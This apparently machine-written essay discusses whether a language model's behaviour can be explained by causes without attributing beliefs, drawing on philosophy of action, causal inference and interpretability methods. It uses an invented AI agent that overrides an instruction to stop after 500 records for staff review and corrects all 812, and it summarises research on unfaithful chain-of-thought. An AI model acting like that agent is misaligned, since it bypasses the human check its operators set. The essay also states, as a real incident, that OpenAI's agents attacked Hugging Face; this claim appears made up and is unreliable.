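# Explaining a model's behaviour by its causes without attributing beliefs or intentions to it

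## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and developers now connect such models to other software so that they can carry out whole tasks as "AI agents". When a model does something unexpected, people usually explain it as they would explain a person's behaviour, by what it believed, wanted or meant to do. Its behaviour also has causes in the text it receives, the computations inside it and the training that shaped those computations. The question is whether these causes can explain the behaviour without mentioning beliefs or intentions, and what people gain or lose by leaving those out. People tend to confuse the claim that an explanation is causal with the claim that it mentions no beliefs. A causal explanation identifies what produced an event and implies what would have happened if that cause had been different. Many philosophers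 would count "She took the umbrella because she believed it would rain" as causal, even though it mentions a belief.

In an invented case, a company sets an AI agent to correct the addresses in 812 customer records. Its instructions are to stop after 500 and wait for a member of staff to check the work. The agent corrects 500 records, then writes in its notes that the limit is 500 but that only 312 remain and the task is to correct them all. It then corrects the rest.

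It is easy to explain this by reasons and say that the model cared more about finishing than about the limit. An explanation by causes might be that the instruction came at the start of a text that had since grown very long, so it had little effect on what the model wrote next, and that training had favoured outputs that completed the task.

If the agent had stopped at 500, we could just as easily have explained its behaviour by reasons, saying that it understood the limit and respected it. When a style of explanation fits whatever happens, its fit on one occasion is poor evidence that it is right. This point comes from *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay prompted by a real incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face after noting that this was probably out of bounds.

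An untested causal explanation is no safer than an untested explanation by reasons. If the agent had stopped, someone could have written that training had favoured obedience to limits. The essay's author had the same problem with a very small model built only to add three-digit numbers: some internal parts that seemed to do the arithmetic on the first examples failed on new ones. The causal account of the 812 records does have the advantage of identifying something an engineer can change, such as where the instruction appears in the text. But an explanation by reasons can also be tested. If finishing mattered so much to the agent, telling it that the last 312 records are duplicates nobody needs should make it more likely to stop.

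### What a language model does

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(next token | all tokens so far). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. A program picks one token, usually at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A page of text takes many hundreds of these steps.

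The weights belong to a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of connected nodes, loosely modelled on neurons, with a weight for the strength of each connection. Information passes from layer to layer, and later layers combine simple patterns into more abstract ones. These patterns form during training without anyone writing them in by hand, as an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes.

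Once training ends, the weights ordinarily stay fixed. The activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, vary from one input to the next. The agent in the example had the same weights at record 501 as at record 1. If it behaved differently at the two points, the difference came either from the text that had accumulated in between, which changed the activations, or from random sampling of the output.

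Training usually has more than one stage. In pretraining, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights on enormous amounts of existing text so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. This alone produces a system that can continue almost any document, including documents in which people explain why they did things. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. "Reward" here is a technical term for a quantity that the training software uses to change weights. It does not imply that the model enjoys or wants anything.

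Many models also write out their working before the final answer, in text that researchers call the chain of thought. The model produces this text token by token, as it does all its output, and the text becomes part of the input for what follows. In an agent, the model can also use tools. It writes a command, such as an instruction to open a file, and other software runs the command and returns the result as more text. The agent with the address records works in a loop like this, and its "notes" are a chain of thought.

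### Belief, desire, intention and reason

Philosophers use the term "propositional attitudes" for belief, desire and other mental states directed at a proposition, such as believing that it is raining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition, as when one employee fears that the office will close and another hopes that it will.

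To believe something is to take it to be true, which needs no conscious attention. A clerk may believe all day that the limit is 500 but think of it only twice. Many philosophers also hold that beliefs help to produce behaviour. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, often include a rule like this: someone who desires E, believes that doing A would bring it about, and has no stronger desire against it will typically come to intend to do A. On such a view, to cite a belief is already to cite a cause. Philosophers agree less about what else a belief requires. Some require an internal representation with the right content and the right use, while others require only a suitable pattern of actual and possible behaviour, so an agent could meet one standard and not the other.

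Desire is hard to separate from belief. The same encyclopedia's *Desire* (2009) describes the most widely held theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, a woman with a tendency to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. So on this theory, the agent's tendency to keep correcting records is not by itself a desire for the records to be correct, and to say that it wanted to finish is also to make a claim about its beliefs.

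In another theory, Timothy Schroeder proposes that an organism desires something when it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. In reinforcement learning, the model learned from reward during training, when outside software scored its outputs and changed its weights. The agent at record 501 has fixed weights and is not learning in that way, so the theory does not readily imply that it desires anything.

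The encyclopedia's *Intention* (2009) explains that an intention is more than a person's strongest desire, because someone who intends to do a thing has in some sense settled on doing it. The word covers a plan for later (the clerk intends to finish by Friday), the aim with which someone acts (she skips lunch with the intention of finishing) and doing something intentionally. One of these can be present without the others. Suppose a man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. The entry suggests that he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. Similarly, "the agent intended to finish" and "the agent intended to break the limit" are different claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

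"Reason" is the most ambiguous of these words. The encyclopedia's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes a normative reason, which counts in favour of an action, from a motivating reason, in the light of which someone acts, and from a reason that merely explains the action. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so her infidelity cannot be a normative reason for anything. Her supposed infidelity is Othello's motivating reason, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. In the sense that matters for language models, a reason explanation shows that an action made sense given the agent's beliefs and desires.

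### Three questions about one output

With these terms it is possible to ask three things about the 812 records, and to keep the answers apart.

A log is enough to establish what happened. The agent changed every record, including the 312 past the limit, and wrote a certain sentence in its notes.

A log alone can't establish what caused a model's behaviour, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise, for example if an instruction had been in another place or the model had been trained differently.

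To ask what reason the system had, if it had one, is to ask what consideration it acted on, which presupposes that it can take something to be true. Some causes of behaviour are not reasons in this sense. A tired clerk may run past the limit because of tiredness, without treating tiredness as a point in favour of going on. People also have reasons they do not act on. Someone who vacuums early may know both that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy a rude neighbour, but act on only one of these reasons.

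Whether the system has experiences is a further question, and it is not at issue here.

The sentence in the agent's notes is part of what happened, but it may not have caused the action, even though it has the form of a reason and comes just before the action. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) set out a simple test that cuts the reasoning short after each sentence and checks what answer the model gives. If the answer has stopped changing by some point, it was already fixed when the model wrote the rest. Reasoning can therefore come before an answer on the page without causing it. The later *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "pre-committed answer" for one that the model has in effect fixed before the reasoning begins.

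*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes another experiment, in which researchers asked 15 leading models of the time pairs of yes/no questions. The questions in each pair differed only in the order of the things compared, so giving the same answer to both would be a contradiction. Models sometimes answered No to both and changed their arguments to fit. Some of these contradictions could come from the models recalling different facts each time, but the researchers found several signs that not all of them did. They did not trace the models' internal computation. Still, the models themselves gave fluent reasons for either answer, much as an observer can for the invented agent whether it stops or carries on.

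None of this shows that written working never affects a model's answer. Models often do better with it than without, and it may well be among the causes of a given answer, but this has to be checked in each case.

### Three strengths of declining to attribute beliefs

Someone who will not say the agent "wanted to finish" may be doing any of three things, which carry quite different commitments.

The boldest position is denial, the claim that the model has no beliefs. *AI and World Models* (2026) states flatly that there are no beliefs, feelings, consciousness or intelligence inside a language model. It points to the human habit of reading a mind into anything that can converse. That habit is a good reason to distrust the impression that a model has beliefs, but it does not show that the impression is false. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) challenges denial, concluding that a wide range of accounts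 of belief and desire imply that agents built on language models can have both. It concedes that philosophers who tie belief to the inner workings of human minds may disagree. Denial about models is narrower than eliminativism, the view of Paul Churchland and others that even people have no beliefs, because the everyday theory of the mind is false.

One can instead suspend judgement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models genuinely have the intentionality or the kinds of agency that people attribute to them, which is a weaker claim than that they lack them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a more specific reason for doubt. An observer can make a fair guess at an animal's drives and compare its behaviour with its signals. A model that only converses produces nothing but utterances,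 and when two of them conflict, it is unclear which, if either, expresses what the model believes. An agent that edits records at least takes actions that an observer can examine.

The most modest option is to leave the words "belief" and "intention" out of the explanation. This is a choice about how to explain behaviour, so people with any view of models' minds can make it, including those who are sure that models have beliefs. Conversely, some instrumentalists deny that beliefs exist but still talk about them because it is useful.

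Avoiding words like "belief" and "intention" may make a model's behaviour harder to predict, since attributing beliefs in order to predict behaviour (Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance") sometimes works well. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 differently worded requests about each of several hundred cases, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the responses predicted the others well. Smolin and Wilder interpret this number as a degree of belief, but they set aside whether belief consists in being predictable in this way, so their result is compatible with denying that the models believe anything.

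The address records are the clearest example of how far evidence can take someone down this scale. Suppose engineers restore the agent to the moment just after record 500 and run it a hundred times from there, with fresh random draws. It passes the limit in 83 runs. When they repeat the instruction at that point and change nothing else, it passes the limit in 4. In another hundred runs, with no reminder and the agent prevented from writing notes, it passes the limit in 81. The case and the figures are invented, but a decent causal explanation of the overrun could look like this. The lack of a fresh reminder made the difference, and the notes had almost no effect. The explanation does not mention beliefs, and they do not seem necessary to it.

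This does not show that the agent has no beliefs. If human clerks were in the same position, with the limit on the first page of a thick file, a slip of paper after record 500 would probably stop most of them too, and the engineers could report that result in the same words. Nobody would conclude that the clerks have no beliefs. We would naturally say that the slip reminded them of the limit, and so worked through a belief. Anyone who thinks the agent has beliefs can say the same of the agent, and the three hundred runs do not contradict that.

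The denier can argue from economy that if explanations never need beliefs, we have no reason to suppose there are any. This argument works only if a belief would have to be something over and above the causes already listed, and the runs do not show that. A complete enough account of the clerk's brain might not mention beliefs either.

To support the claim that the agent does not believe the limit is 500, someone would need a theory of what belief requires and evidence that the agent does not meet those requirements. If belief requires an internal representation, they would need to search the activations for a state that carries this content and that the model uses accordingly. Reruns that vary only the text cannot show that no such state exists. If belief is a pattern in behaviour, the reruns are relevant, and they count slightly against the claim, because stopping when reminded is one of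 the things a believer would do.

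## Explaining people by their reasons or by causes

When we say that the clerks stopped because a slip of paper reminded them of the limit, we cite a belief, but it is less obvious that the belief caused them to stop. For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers and social scientists held that giving someone's reasons makes sense of what they did, and that this is different from finding causes. If they were right, we can't cite a belief as the cause of an action, so a causal explanation of what the clerks did would have to leave out their beliefs.

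### Laws and calculations in history

In 1942 the philosopher Carl Hempel published "The Function of General Laws in History". According to *Hempel after 70 years* (2012), he held that all scientific explanations have the same logical structure. They derive a statement of what happened from general laws and statements of particular fact. Hempel's example was a car radiator that cracks overnight. The facts are that the car stood in the street, the radiator was full of water and tightly closed, and the temperature fell well below freezing. The laws describe how water behaves as it freezes. Anyone who knew all this the evening before could have predicted the crack.

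Historians rarely state the laws their explanations rely on. Hempel thought this was because the laws are too familiar to mention or too hard to state precisely, so historians offer an "explanation sketch" for further research to fill in. Karl Popper, who had a similar theory, gave the first division of Poland in 1772 as an example. We explain it by saying that Poland could not resist the combined power of Russia, Prussia and Austria, and we take for granted that a vastly outnumbered army does not beat one that is equally well armed and led.

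Historians also say they have to put themselves in another person's place. Hempel accepted this as a way of thinking up hypotheses, but he did not think it was necessary or that it made the hypotheses true. A historian who cannot imagine being a paranoid ruler may still explain the ruler's actions using what psychologists know about paranoia.

William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), replied that Hempel had missed what historians are often trying to do. In the summer of 1688 Louis XIV withdrew military pressure from Holland, which allowed William of Orange to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan called this the greatest mistake of Louis's life and explained it by reconstructing his calculation. Louis expected a landing in England to start a long civil war, which would leave him free to conquer Europe. The withdrawal made sense given that expectation, even though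 the expectation was wrong.

Dray called this a "rational explanation". It presents the action as the thing to have done from the agent's point of view, rather than as what people generally do in such circumstances. Louis need not have gone through the calculation consciously, and the historian need not approve of it. But if Louis's reported reasons would not have favoured withdrawal even on his own assumptions, the historian has not yet found a rational explanation.

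Dray thought that such explanations rely on principles of action, which differ from laws in how exceptions affect them. If it is a law that people take an umbrella when rain is forecast, then everyone who goes out without one counts against it. The principle that an umbrella is the thing to take when rain is forecast can still hold despite these people, because they may be careless. Dray conceded that a great many exceptions would create a presumption against a principle, but he did not think they would force anyone to give it up.

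A sentence with "because" in it may be ambiguous between the two kinds of explanation. Trevelyan also wrote that it was no wonder King William, who had weak lungs, stayed away from the smoke of London when he could. Dray pointed out that this could mean either that anyone with weak lungs would have done so or that anyone sensible would have.

*Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out two patterns of explanation. In Dray's, an agent was in a certain kind of situation, the thing to do in that situation is x, and therefore the agent did x. The conclusion does not follow, because people do not always act on such principles. Hempel's version adds that the agent was rational at the time, and it replaces the principle with a generalisation that any rational agent in that situation will probably do x. These premises do give grounds for expecting the action, but they turn Dray's appraisal of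 what to do into a claim about how rational people behave.

Dray could say that the historian already knows Louis withdrew and only wants to know his reasons, but Louis may have had more than one. Trevelyan mentions that Louis was also annoyed with James II of England, who had just refused his help. To say that the calculation moved Louis more than the annoyance did, the historian needs more than the fact that the calculation supported withdrawing.

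### Rules, meanings and winks

The German sociologist Max Weber wanted explanations to give both reasons and causes. In *Economy and Society*, published soon after his death in 1920, he defined sociology as a science that interprets social action in order to explain its course and effects causally. He thought an explanation should be adequate in meaning, which requires that the motive make sense of the action. It should also be causally adequate, which requires evidence from experience that such actions do tend to follow.

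One of Weber's examples was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, it makes sense to spend the poorer coin and keep the better one. Weber observed that we can learn how far people actually did this only from evidence about which coins went out of circulation. He also held that finding a statistical regularity does not amount to understanding what people were doing if nobody can make sense of it.

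In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), Peter Winch objected to Weber's use of statistics to check interpretations of what people do. Winch thought that an observer who has misunderstood people's actions needs a better interpretation, not more statistics. He argued that someone could know how likely each Chinese word is to occur without understanding Chinese.

Winch claimed that meaningful behaviour follows rules, and that a rule exists only where it is possible to make a mistake. A visitor who has never heard of chess could watch a thousand games and notice that a bishop always stays on squares of one colour. But she would have to grasp the rules as the players do to know that moving it to the other colour is illegal and not just rare. The participants' rules also determine which acts are of the same kind. A physicist can choose which events to count as the same kind, but whether two people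 are both praying depends on what counts as prayer in their religion.

Charles Taylor argued in "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971) that some practices could not exist without the ideas of the people who take part in them. To negotiate, people have to see themselves as separate parties who are free to agree or walk away. Taylor contrasted this with accounts of traditional Japanese villages, where people valued unanimous decisions so highly that a split into two opposed parties would have been a breakdown. An observer who called the villagers' way of making decisions "bargaining" would have misdescribed it before trying to explain it. Taylor also argued that neutral data could not settle disagreements over how to interpret a practice, because we have to defend one interpretation by appealing to our interpretations of other practices.

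The best-known example comes from Gilbert Ryle, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz took it up in his essay "Thick Description" (1973). Two boys rapidly close their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking to a friend. A third boy parodies the wink. A camera would record much the same movement for all three. A "thin" description covers only the movement, while a "thick" one includes what the boy was doing, which requires knowing that there is such a thing as winking. Geertz concluded that the study of culture is a search for meaning and not for laws.

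The example of the boys is good evidence that a record of someone's movements is not enough to tell us what they did, but it does little to show that causes are irrelevant. We would naturally say that the winker's eyelid closed because he meant to signal to his friend and the twitcher's closed because of a spasm, which sounds like a difference in causes.

### The argument that an intention cannot be a cause

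Many philosophers in 1963 would have rejected that last step because, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. On their view, someone who says "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" is not citing the decision as a cause of the kneeling. One of their main grounds was the logical-connection argument, which Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, attributes to A. I. Melden and Winch, among others. Applied to intentions, it runs as follows.

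1. A cause is distinct from its effect, so it must be possible to describe the cause without mentioning the effect. We can describe a lightning strike without mentioning the fire it started, and only experience teaches us that the two go together.
2. It is not possible to describe an intention without mentioning the action. Gilbert's intention to kneel is an intention *to kneel*, and if we leave the kneeling out we no longer know which intention we are talking about.
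3. So an intention is not a cause of the action.

Georg Henrik von Wright gave a subtler version in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971). Suppose a man intends to bring something about, thinks he has to do a certain thing to achieve it, and so sets himself to do it. Von Wright held that we cannot verify the man's intention and belief without relying on what he does, or verify that his movements amount to this action without relying on his intention and belief. He thought that we should be able to verify a cause and its effect independently of each other.

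### Davidson's reply

Davidson answered in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He accepted that reasons make sense of actions. In his account, a person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude to actions of some kind, such as a desire or a sense of duty, and believes that this action is of that kind. But he denied that making sense of an action is enough to explain it.

A man who wants to lose weight and thinks that exercise would help may exercise only because a friend goes to the gym on Tuesdays. His wish to lose weight makes exercising sensible whether or not it is why he exercises, so explaining what made it sensible does not distinguish the two cases. Something else must distinguish acting because of a reason from merely having the reason and acting, and Davidson saw no candidate for this except causation.

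People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In one of Donald Davidson's examples, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely believe they acted from the kinder motive and be mistaken. If neither motive had caused the poisoning, it is hard to say what they would be mistaken about.

This is an argument from the lack of an alternative, as Davidson was aware, so its strength depends on how weak the alternatives are. Melden had proposed that we explain an action by placing it in a pattern of rules and circumstances, which requires no causes. When a driver approaching a turn raises his arm, for example, we explain the movement by saying that he is signalling. But the driver might know that he ought to signal, and know how, and yet raise his arm to wave at somebody. The pattern fits the wave too unless it includes his raising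 his arm *in order to* signal, and including that takes for granted the connection we wanted to explain.

Davidson also replied directly that the logical-connection argument confuses events with descriptions of them. Someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler performs one action that has several descriptions. How we describe two events can affect whether a sentence about them is true by logic alone, but not whether one caused the other. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" could hardly be false, yet something did cause the fire, and an investigator can find out what it was. We also often describe things by their causes, as when we call an injury a burn, and nobody infers that heat does not cause burns. So the first premise is false if it means that every description of a cause must leave out its effect. At most, the cause must have some description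 that leaves out the effect.

The logical link between wanting and doing is weak. "I wanted to turn on the light" does not imply that I turned it on. Davidson compared desires with solubility, which we define by what happens in water. If sugar is soluble and somebody puts it in water, it follows that it dissolves, but calling it soluble is still slightly informative, since sand would not have dissolved. Mentioning a desire is more informative, because desires also show in feelings and in actions other than the one we want to explain.

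Von Wright's version holds up better against this because it is about how we find things out rather than how we describe them. Still, physicians could once recognise some infections only by their symptoms, even though the infections caused those symptoms. Margolis (1991), in *Farewell to Davidson's theory of action*, nevertheless judges Davidson's theory untenable and thinks von Wright restored an option Davidson had ruled out.

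A harder problem is that a belief and desire can cause the movement they give a reason for without the person acting intentionally. Davidson himself later described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson gave up his earlier hope of stating sufficient conditions for acting intentionally. So causation may be necessary for acting on a reason, but it is not sufficient.

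Philosophers also disagree about what a reason is. Davidson took reasons to be states of mind. On the rival view, a reason is *what* someone believes or desires, such as the fact that it is raining, and so is not mental. Hans-Johann Glock considers this the real conflict between Davidson and Wittgenstein's followers. Davidson's essay contains the beginnings of an answer, which is that a belief explains an action even if it is false, as Othello's did. Someone who calls the fact the reason can therefore still agree that the belief was a cause.

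### Causes without laws about the mind

Davidson agreed with Hempel that explanations by reasons are causal, but denied that every causal explanation needs a law of the kind Hempel described. If every one did, explanations by reasons would be hard to defend, since nobody can state a law that predicts what a person with a given desire will do. People weigh considerations against each other, and one that looks decisive afterwards may have been one of many at the time.

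Davidson replied that we can know that one thing caused another without knowing the law. Someone who sees a rock break a window is certain of the cause but could not say which blows break which windows. A causal claim implies only that some law covers the two events, perhaps in quite different terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. Davidson thought it only slightly less ridiculous to look for one about hurricanes and catastrophes. Similarly, the laws behind an action might be about only nerve cells and chemistry.

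In "Mental Events" (1970) Davidson went further and argued that there are no strict laws about events described in mental terms, partly because we work out what people believe and want by assuming they are largely rational, a standard that has no place in physics. He also claimed that mental events cause physical ones and that every causal relation falls under a strict law. It follows that a mental event which causes a physical one must also have a physical description, since a strict law could cover it only under that description. On this view, which he called "anomalous monism", each such mental event is a physical event, but no strict law connects descriptions of beliefs with descriptions of brains.

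Many critics have replied that this leaves mental properties with no causal role. If the laws involve only physical properties, an event seems to have its effects because of those properties. Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives the example of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness of her singing. Perhaps the event in the clerk's brain likewise stops his hand, and it makes no difference that the event is a belief about a limit. That would be awkward for Davidson, because an explanation by reasons cites what the person believes, not merely the occurrence of an event that happens to be a belief.

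Davidson answered that causation is a relation between events, however we describe them, so it makes no sense to ask under which description one event caused another. This does not quite meet the worry, since we can surely ask which features of the singing mattered. A better answer may be to consider what would have happened otherwise. Nonsense syllables at the same pitch would also have broken the glass, but if the slip had convinced the clerk that there was no limit, he would probably have gone on working. By this test, the content of the belief made a difference and the meaning of the song did not. The critic can respond that a clerk with a different belief would also have had a different brain state, and that the brain state alone caused what he did. Philosophers have not settled this objection, which is the most serious one to Davidson's conclusion.

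### Interpreting a practice and explaining it

Davidson's argument is about one person's reasons for one action, whereas Geertz and other anthropologists wanted to understand the practices of whole peoples. In *On Anthropological Knowledge*, Dan Sperber (1985) argued that much of what looks like explanation in anthropology does not explain.

Sperber distinguishes descriptions, which are adequate if they are true, from interpretations, which are adequate if they are faithful. An interpretation represents something that already has content, such as a speech or a thought, and is faithful if it shares the relevant content. Translations, summaries and indirect reports, such as "he said that he had done it for them", are all interpretations. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and the interpreter decides what to condense, what to add and which words the audience will understand. Two honest people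 may therefore report the same speech quite differently, and nobody could reconstruct the speech from either report.

His main example is E. E. Evans-Pritchard's work on the religion of the Nuer, a people of Sudan. Evans-Pritchard heard a man defend himself to his family, who suspected that he sacrificed so many cattle because he loved meat. The man said he had killed the animals for his family's sake, and kept repeating a phrase that Evans-Pritchard translated as "the ransom of their lives with cattle". From such material Evans-Pritchard concluded that through sacrifice "man makes a kind of bargain with his God".

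Sperber asks who is asserting this. Evans-Pritchard did not believe that God was making bargains, and if a Nuer had said exactly that, Evans-Pritchard would presumably have quoted him. Sperber concludes that the sentence is a compromise between Nuer thought and the means of expression available to Evans-Pritchard. Even the man with the cattle may have been quoting a traditional formula rather than stating his own opinion, so that his critics would have to challenge tradition or leave him alone.

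Anthropologists go further when they claim that a practice has the same meaning in every society, for example that sacrifice is always an act of communion. Such interpretive generalisations are offered as if they explained the practice. Sperber contrasts this one with "all elephants are grey", which rules out other colours, so one white elephant would put it in doubt. "All sacrifices are communions" means only that whatever we can interpret as a sacrifice we can also interpret as a communion. Evans-Pritchard found the communion theory of little help with the Nuer and borrowed phrases from other theories that suited them better. Sperber sees these theories as interpretive tools, so finding one unhelpful in a particular case does not refute it.

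Such a generalisation therefore does not explain why anyone sacrifices an ox or why the practice lasts. Sperber (1996), in *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture*, says that the second chapter of his later book contrasts interpretive explanations with causal ones. According to Ananth (2001), in *Book Review*, the complaint there is that interpretive generalisation does not supply the causal factors that would explain how cultural representations emerge and develop.

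Sperber may overstate his case when he says these generalisations cannot be refuted. If interpretations can be more or less faithful, some readings of a rite will be so unfaithful that no competent ethnographer would accept them, and this would count against a theory that required such readings. But nobody has said how unfaithful a reading must be before it is ruled out, so the theory's supporters could nearly always keep defending it. His criticism also applies much less to single cases, since he grants that we can interpret one person's words and thoughts very faithfully. Trevelyan's account of Louis XIV is about one man's calculation in one summer, and a letter in which Louis expected William to win quickly would count heavily against it.

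Winch and Taylor's side replies that people's understanding of a practice is part of what makes it that practice. If nobody had the idea of voting, there would be slips of paper in boxes but no election. An anthropologist who sets aside the participants' ideas to look for causes is no longer studying the practice she meant to explain.

This reply is right as an argument for interpretation, and Sperber accepts most of it. He says that one cannot describe an election, a mass or a football game without taking the participants' ideas into account, and that what makes someone pope is being chosen as pope by the competent people. He thinks interpretations can even serve as scientific evidence if the ethnographer says whose words or thoughts they represent and how. But the reply does not rule out that those ideas are also causes. The voters' belief that they are voting helps to make the event an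 election, and it may also have helped to bring them to the polling station. Sperber's own causal account of culture includes mental representations among its causes, so he is not asking anyone to stop citing them.

If Davidson is right, a causal explanation can cite a belief, so anyone who wants to leave beliefs out needs a further argument. The same is true when explaining a language model's behaviour, where that argument might start from doubts about whether the model has beliefs.

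## What makes an explanation of a model causal

Davidson's argument leaves open what makes an explanation causal. The case of the clerk suggested asking what he would have done if the slip of paper had convinced him that there was no limit. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward based an account of causation on questions of this kind. People who study language models are unusually well placed to answer them, because they can change one number inside a model and run it again with everything else the same.

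### Observing and intervening

On Woodward's account, X causes Y if an intervention on X would, in at least some circumstances, change Y or its probability. An intervention sets X from outside, overriding whatever usually determines it, and can affect Y only through X. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down by hand will not make it rain. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes causal claims, on this view, as claims about what happens under interventions.

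The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes prediction from causation. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when we observe that X has the value x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls these "seeing" and "doing", and illustrates doing with the question of whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin.

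Suppose the company with the address-correcting agent has logs of 200 earlier jobs that had a limit. In 100 of them, the agent's notes said that the task was to finish everything, and it passed the limit in 90 of those. It passed the limit in only 20 of the other 100. So P(passes | note) is 0.9 and P(passes | no note) is 0.2. The engineers then rerun all 200 jobs twice, once inserting the note and once deleting any such note. The agent passes the limit in 112 of the reruns with the note and 108 without it. P(passes | do(note)) is 0.56 and P(passes | do(no note)) is 0.54, so the note makes almost no difference. In long jobs, the original instruction is far back in the text, which could have made both the note and the overrun more common.

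Almost any activation in a network passes Woodward's test, because altering it enough would change the output slightly. Calling an activation "a cause" is therefore not very informative. A useful explanation also includes which changes matter, how much, and under what conditions.

The third kind of question in Pearl's scheme is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the scheme to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations behind a model's outputs. They argue that observations alone do not justify claims about the effects of an intervention, and that interventions alone do not justify claims about what would have happened in a particular case.

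### Mechanisms and their parts

Someone who knows only that aspirin relieves headaches has causal knowledge by Woodward's test, but does not know how the drug works. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in "Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000) that explaining something means describing its mechanism. A mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain result from certain starting conditions.

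Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a small mechanism of this sort in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of internal parts estimates the sum at around 92. In parallel, another set finds the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school but not the one they found inside the model.

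In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test for whether a part belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour. Changing the part must change the behaviour, and making the whole system produce the behaviour must change what the part does. Neuroscientists look for both when they check whether damage to a brain region harms memory and whether the region becomes more active when people try to remember something. The second requirement helps to exclude things that merely keep the system running. Cutting the power to a data centre would stop a model from refusing requests, but making the model refuse does not change the power supply.

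Philosophers dispute whether the second half of Craver's test involves an intervention in Woodward's sense, since nobody can change what a whole system does without changing some of its parts. The test is still a useful guide to research because it requires two kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse.

### What set off the output and what shaped the model

When someone presses a key and the cursor moves, the key press sets off the movement, but that key moves the cursor instead of printing a letter because of how people designed the keyboard and wrote the software. Dretske called the key press a triggering cause and the work of the designers and programmers a structuring cause.

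For a language model, the prompt is the triggering cause of the output, and training is the structuring cause, since it produced the weights that make the model respond to that prompt as it does. Researchers study the trigger by changing the prompt or an activation while leaving the weights alone. To study the training, they would have to train another copy of the model on different data or with different rewards, then give both copies the same prompt. They do the first kind of experiment far more often because training a large model is expensive. Such experiments can show how the model produces a refusal, for example, but not why training led to a model that refuses in this way.

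### Four kinds of experiment

A model's refusals are a convenient example, which Joshi and colleagues also use. Suppose researchers have several hundred prompts, and the model refuses some and answers others.

The simplest method is to train a **probe**. Researchers run every prompt, record the activations at one layer, and label each record "refused" or "answered". They then fit a small classifier to these records. It is often linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and predicts a refusal if the total is high enough. Finally, they test the classifier on prompts it was not fitted to. If it does well, the activations at that layer contain information that predicts refusal. This evidence is only observational. An earlier layer might encode that a prompt mentions weapons, and this might affect both the activations that the probe reads and, by a separate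 route, the refusal. The probe would then be accurate even if nothing in the model used those activations to refuse.

In an **ablation**, researchers disable a component, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many prompts. If the model refused 95 of 100 harmful requests before the ablation and refuses 20 after it, the component affects refusals on those prompts. The component may not be specific to refusal, since disabling one that helps the model process English would probably also reduce refusals. Researchers therefore need to check that the model's other abilities are intact. A null result is also hard to interpret, because another component may compensate for the disabled one.

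**Activation patching** is more precise because it replaces an activation with one that the same network produced on a similar prompt. Suppose researchers want to know how a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The right answer is Austin, but it becomes Sacramento if they replace "Dallas" with "Oakland". The network computes a score for every token before it computes probabilities, and the score for Austin minus the score for Sacramento measures how strongly the output favours Austin over Sacramento.

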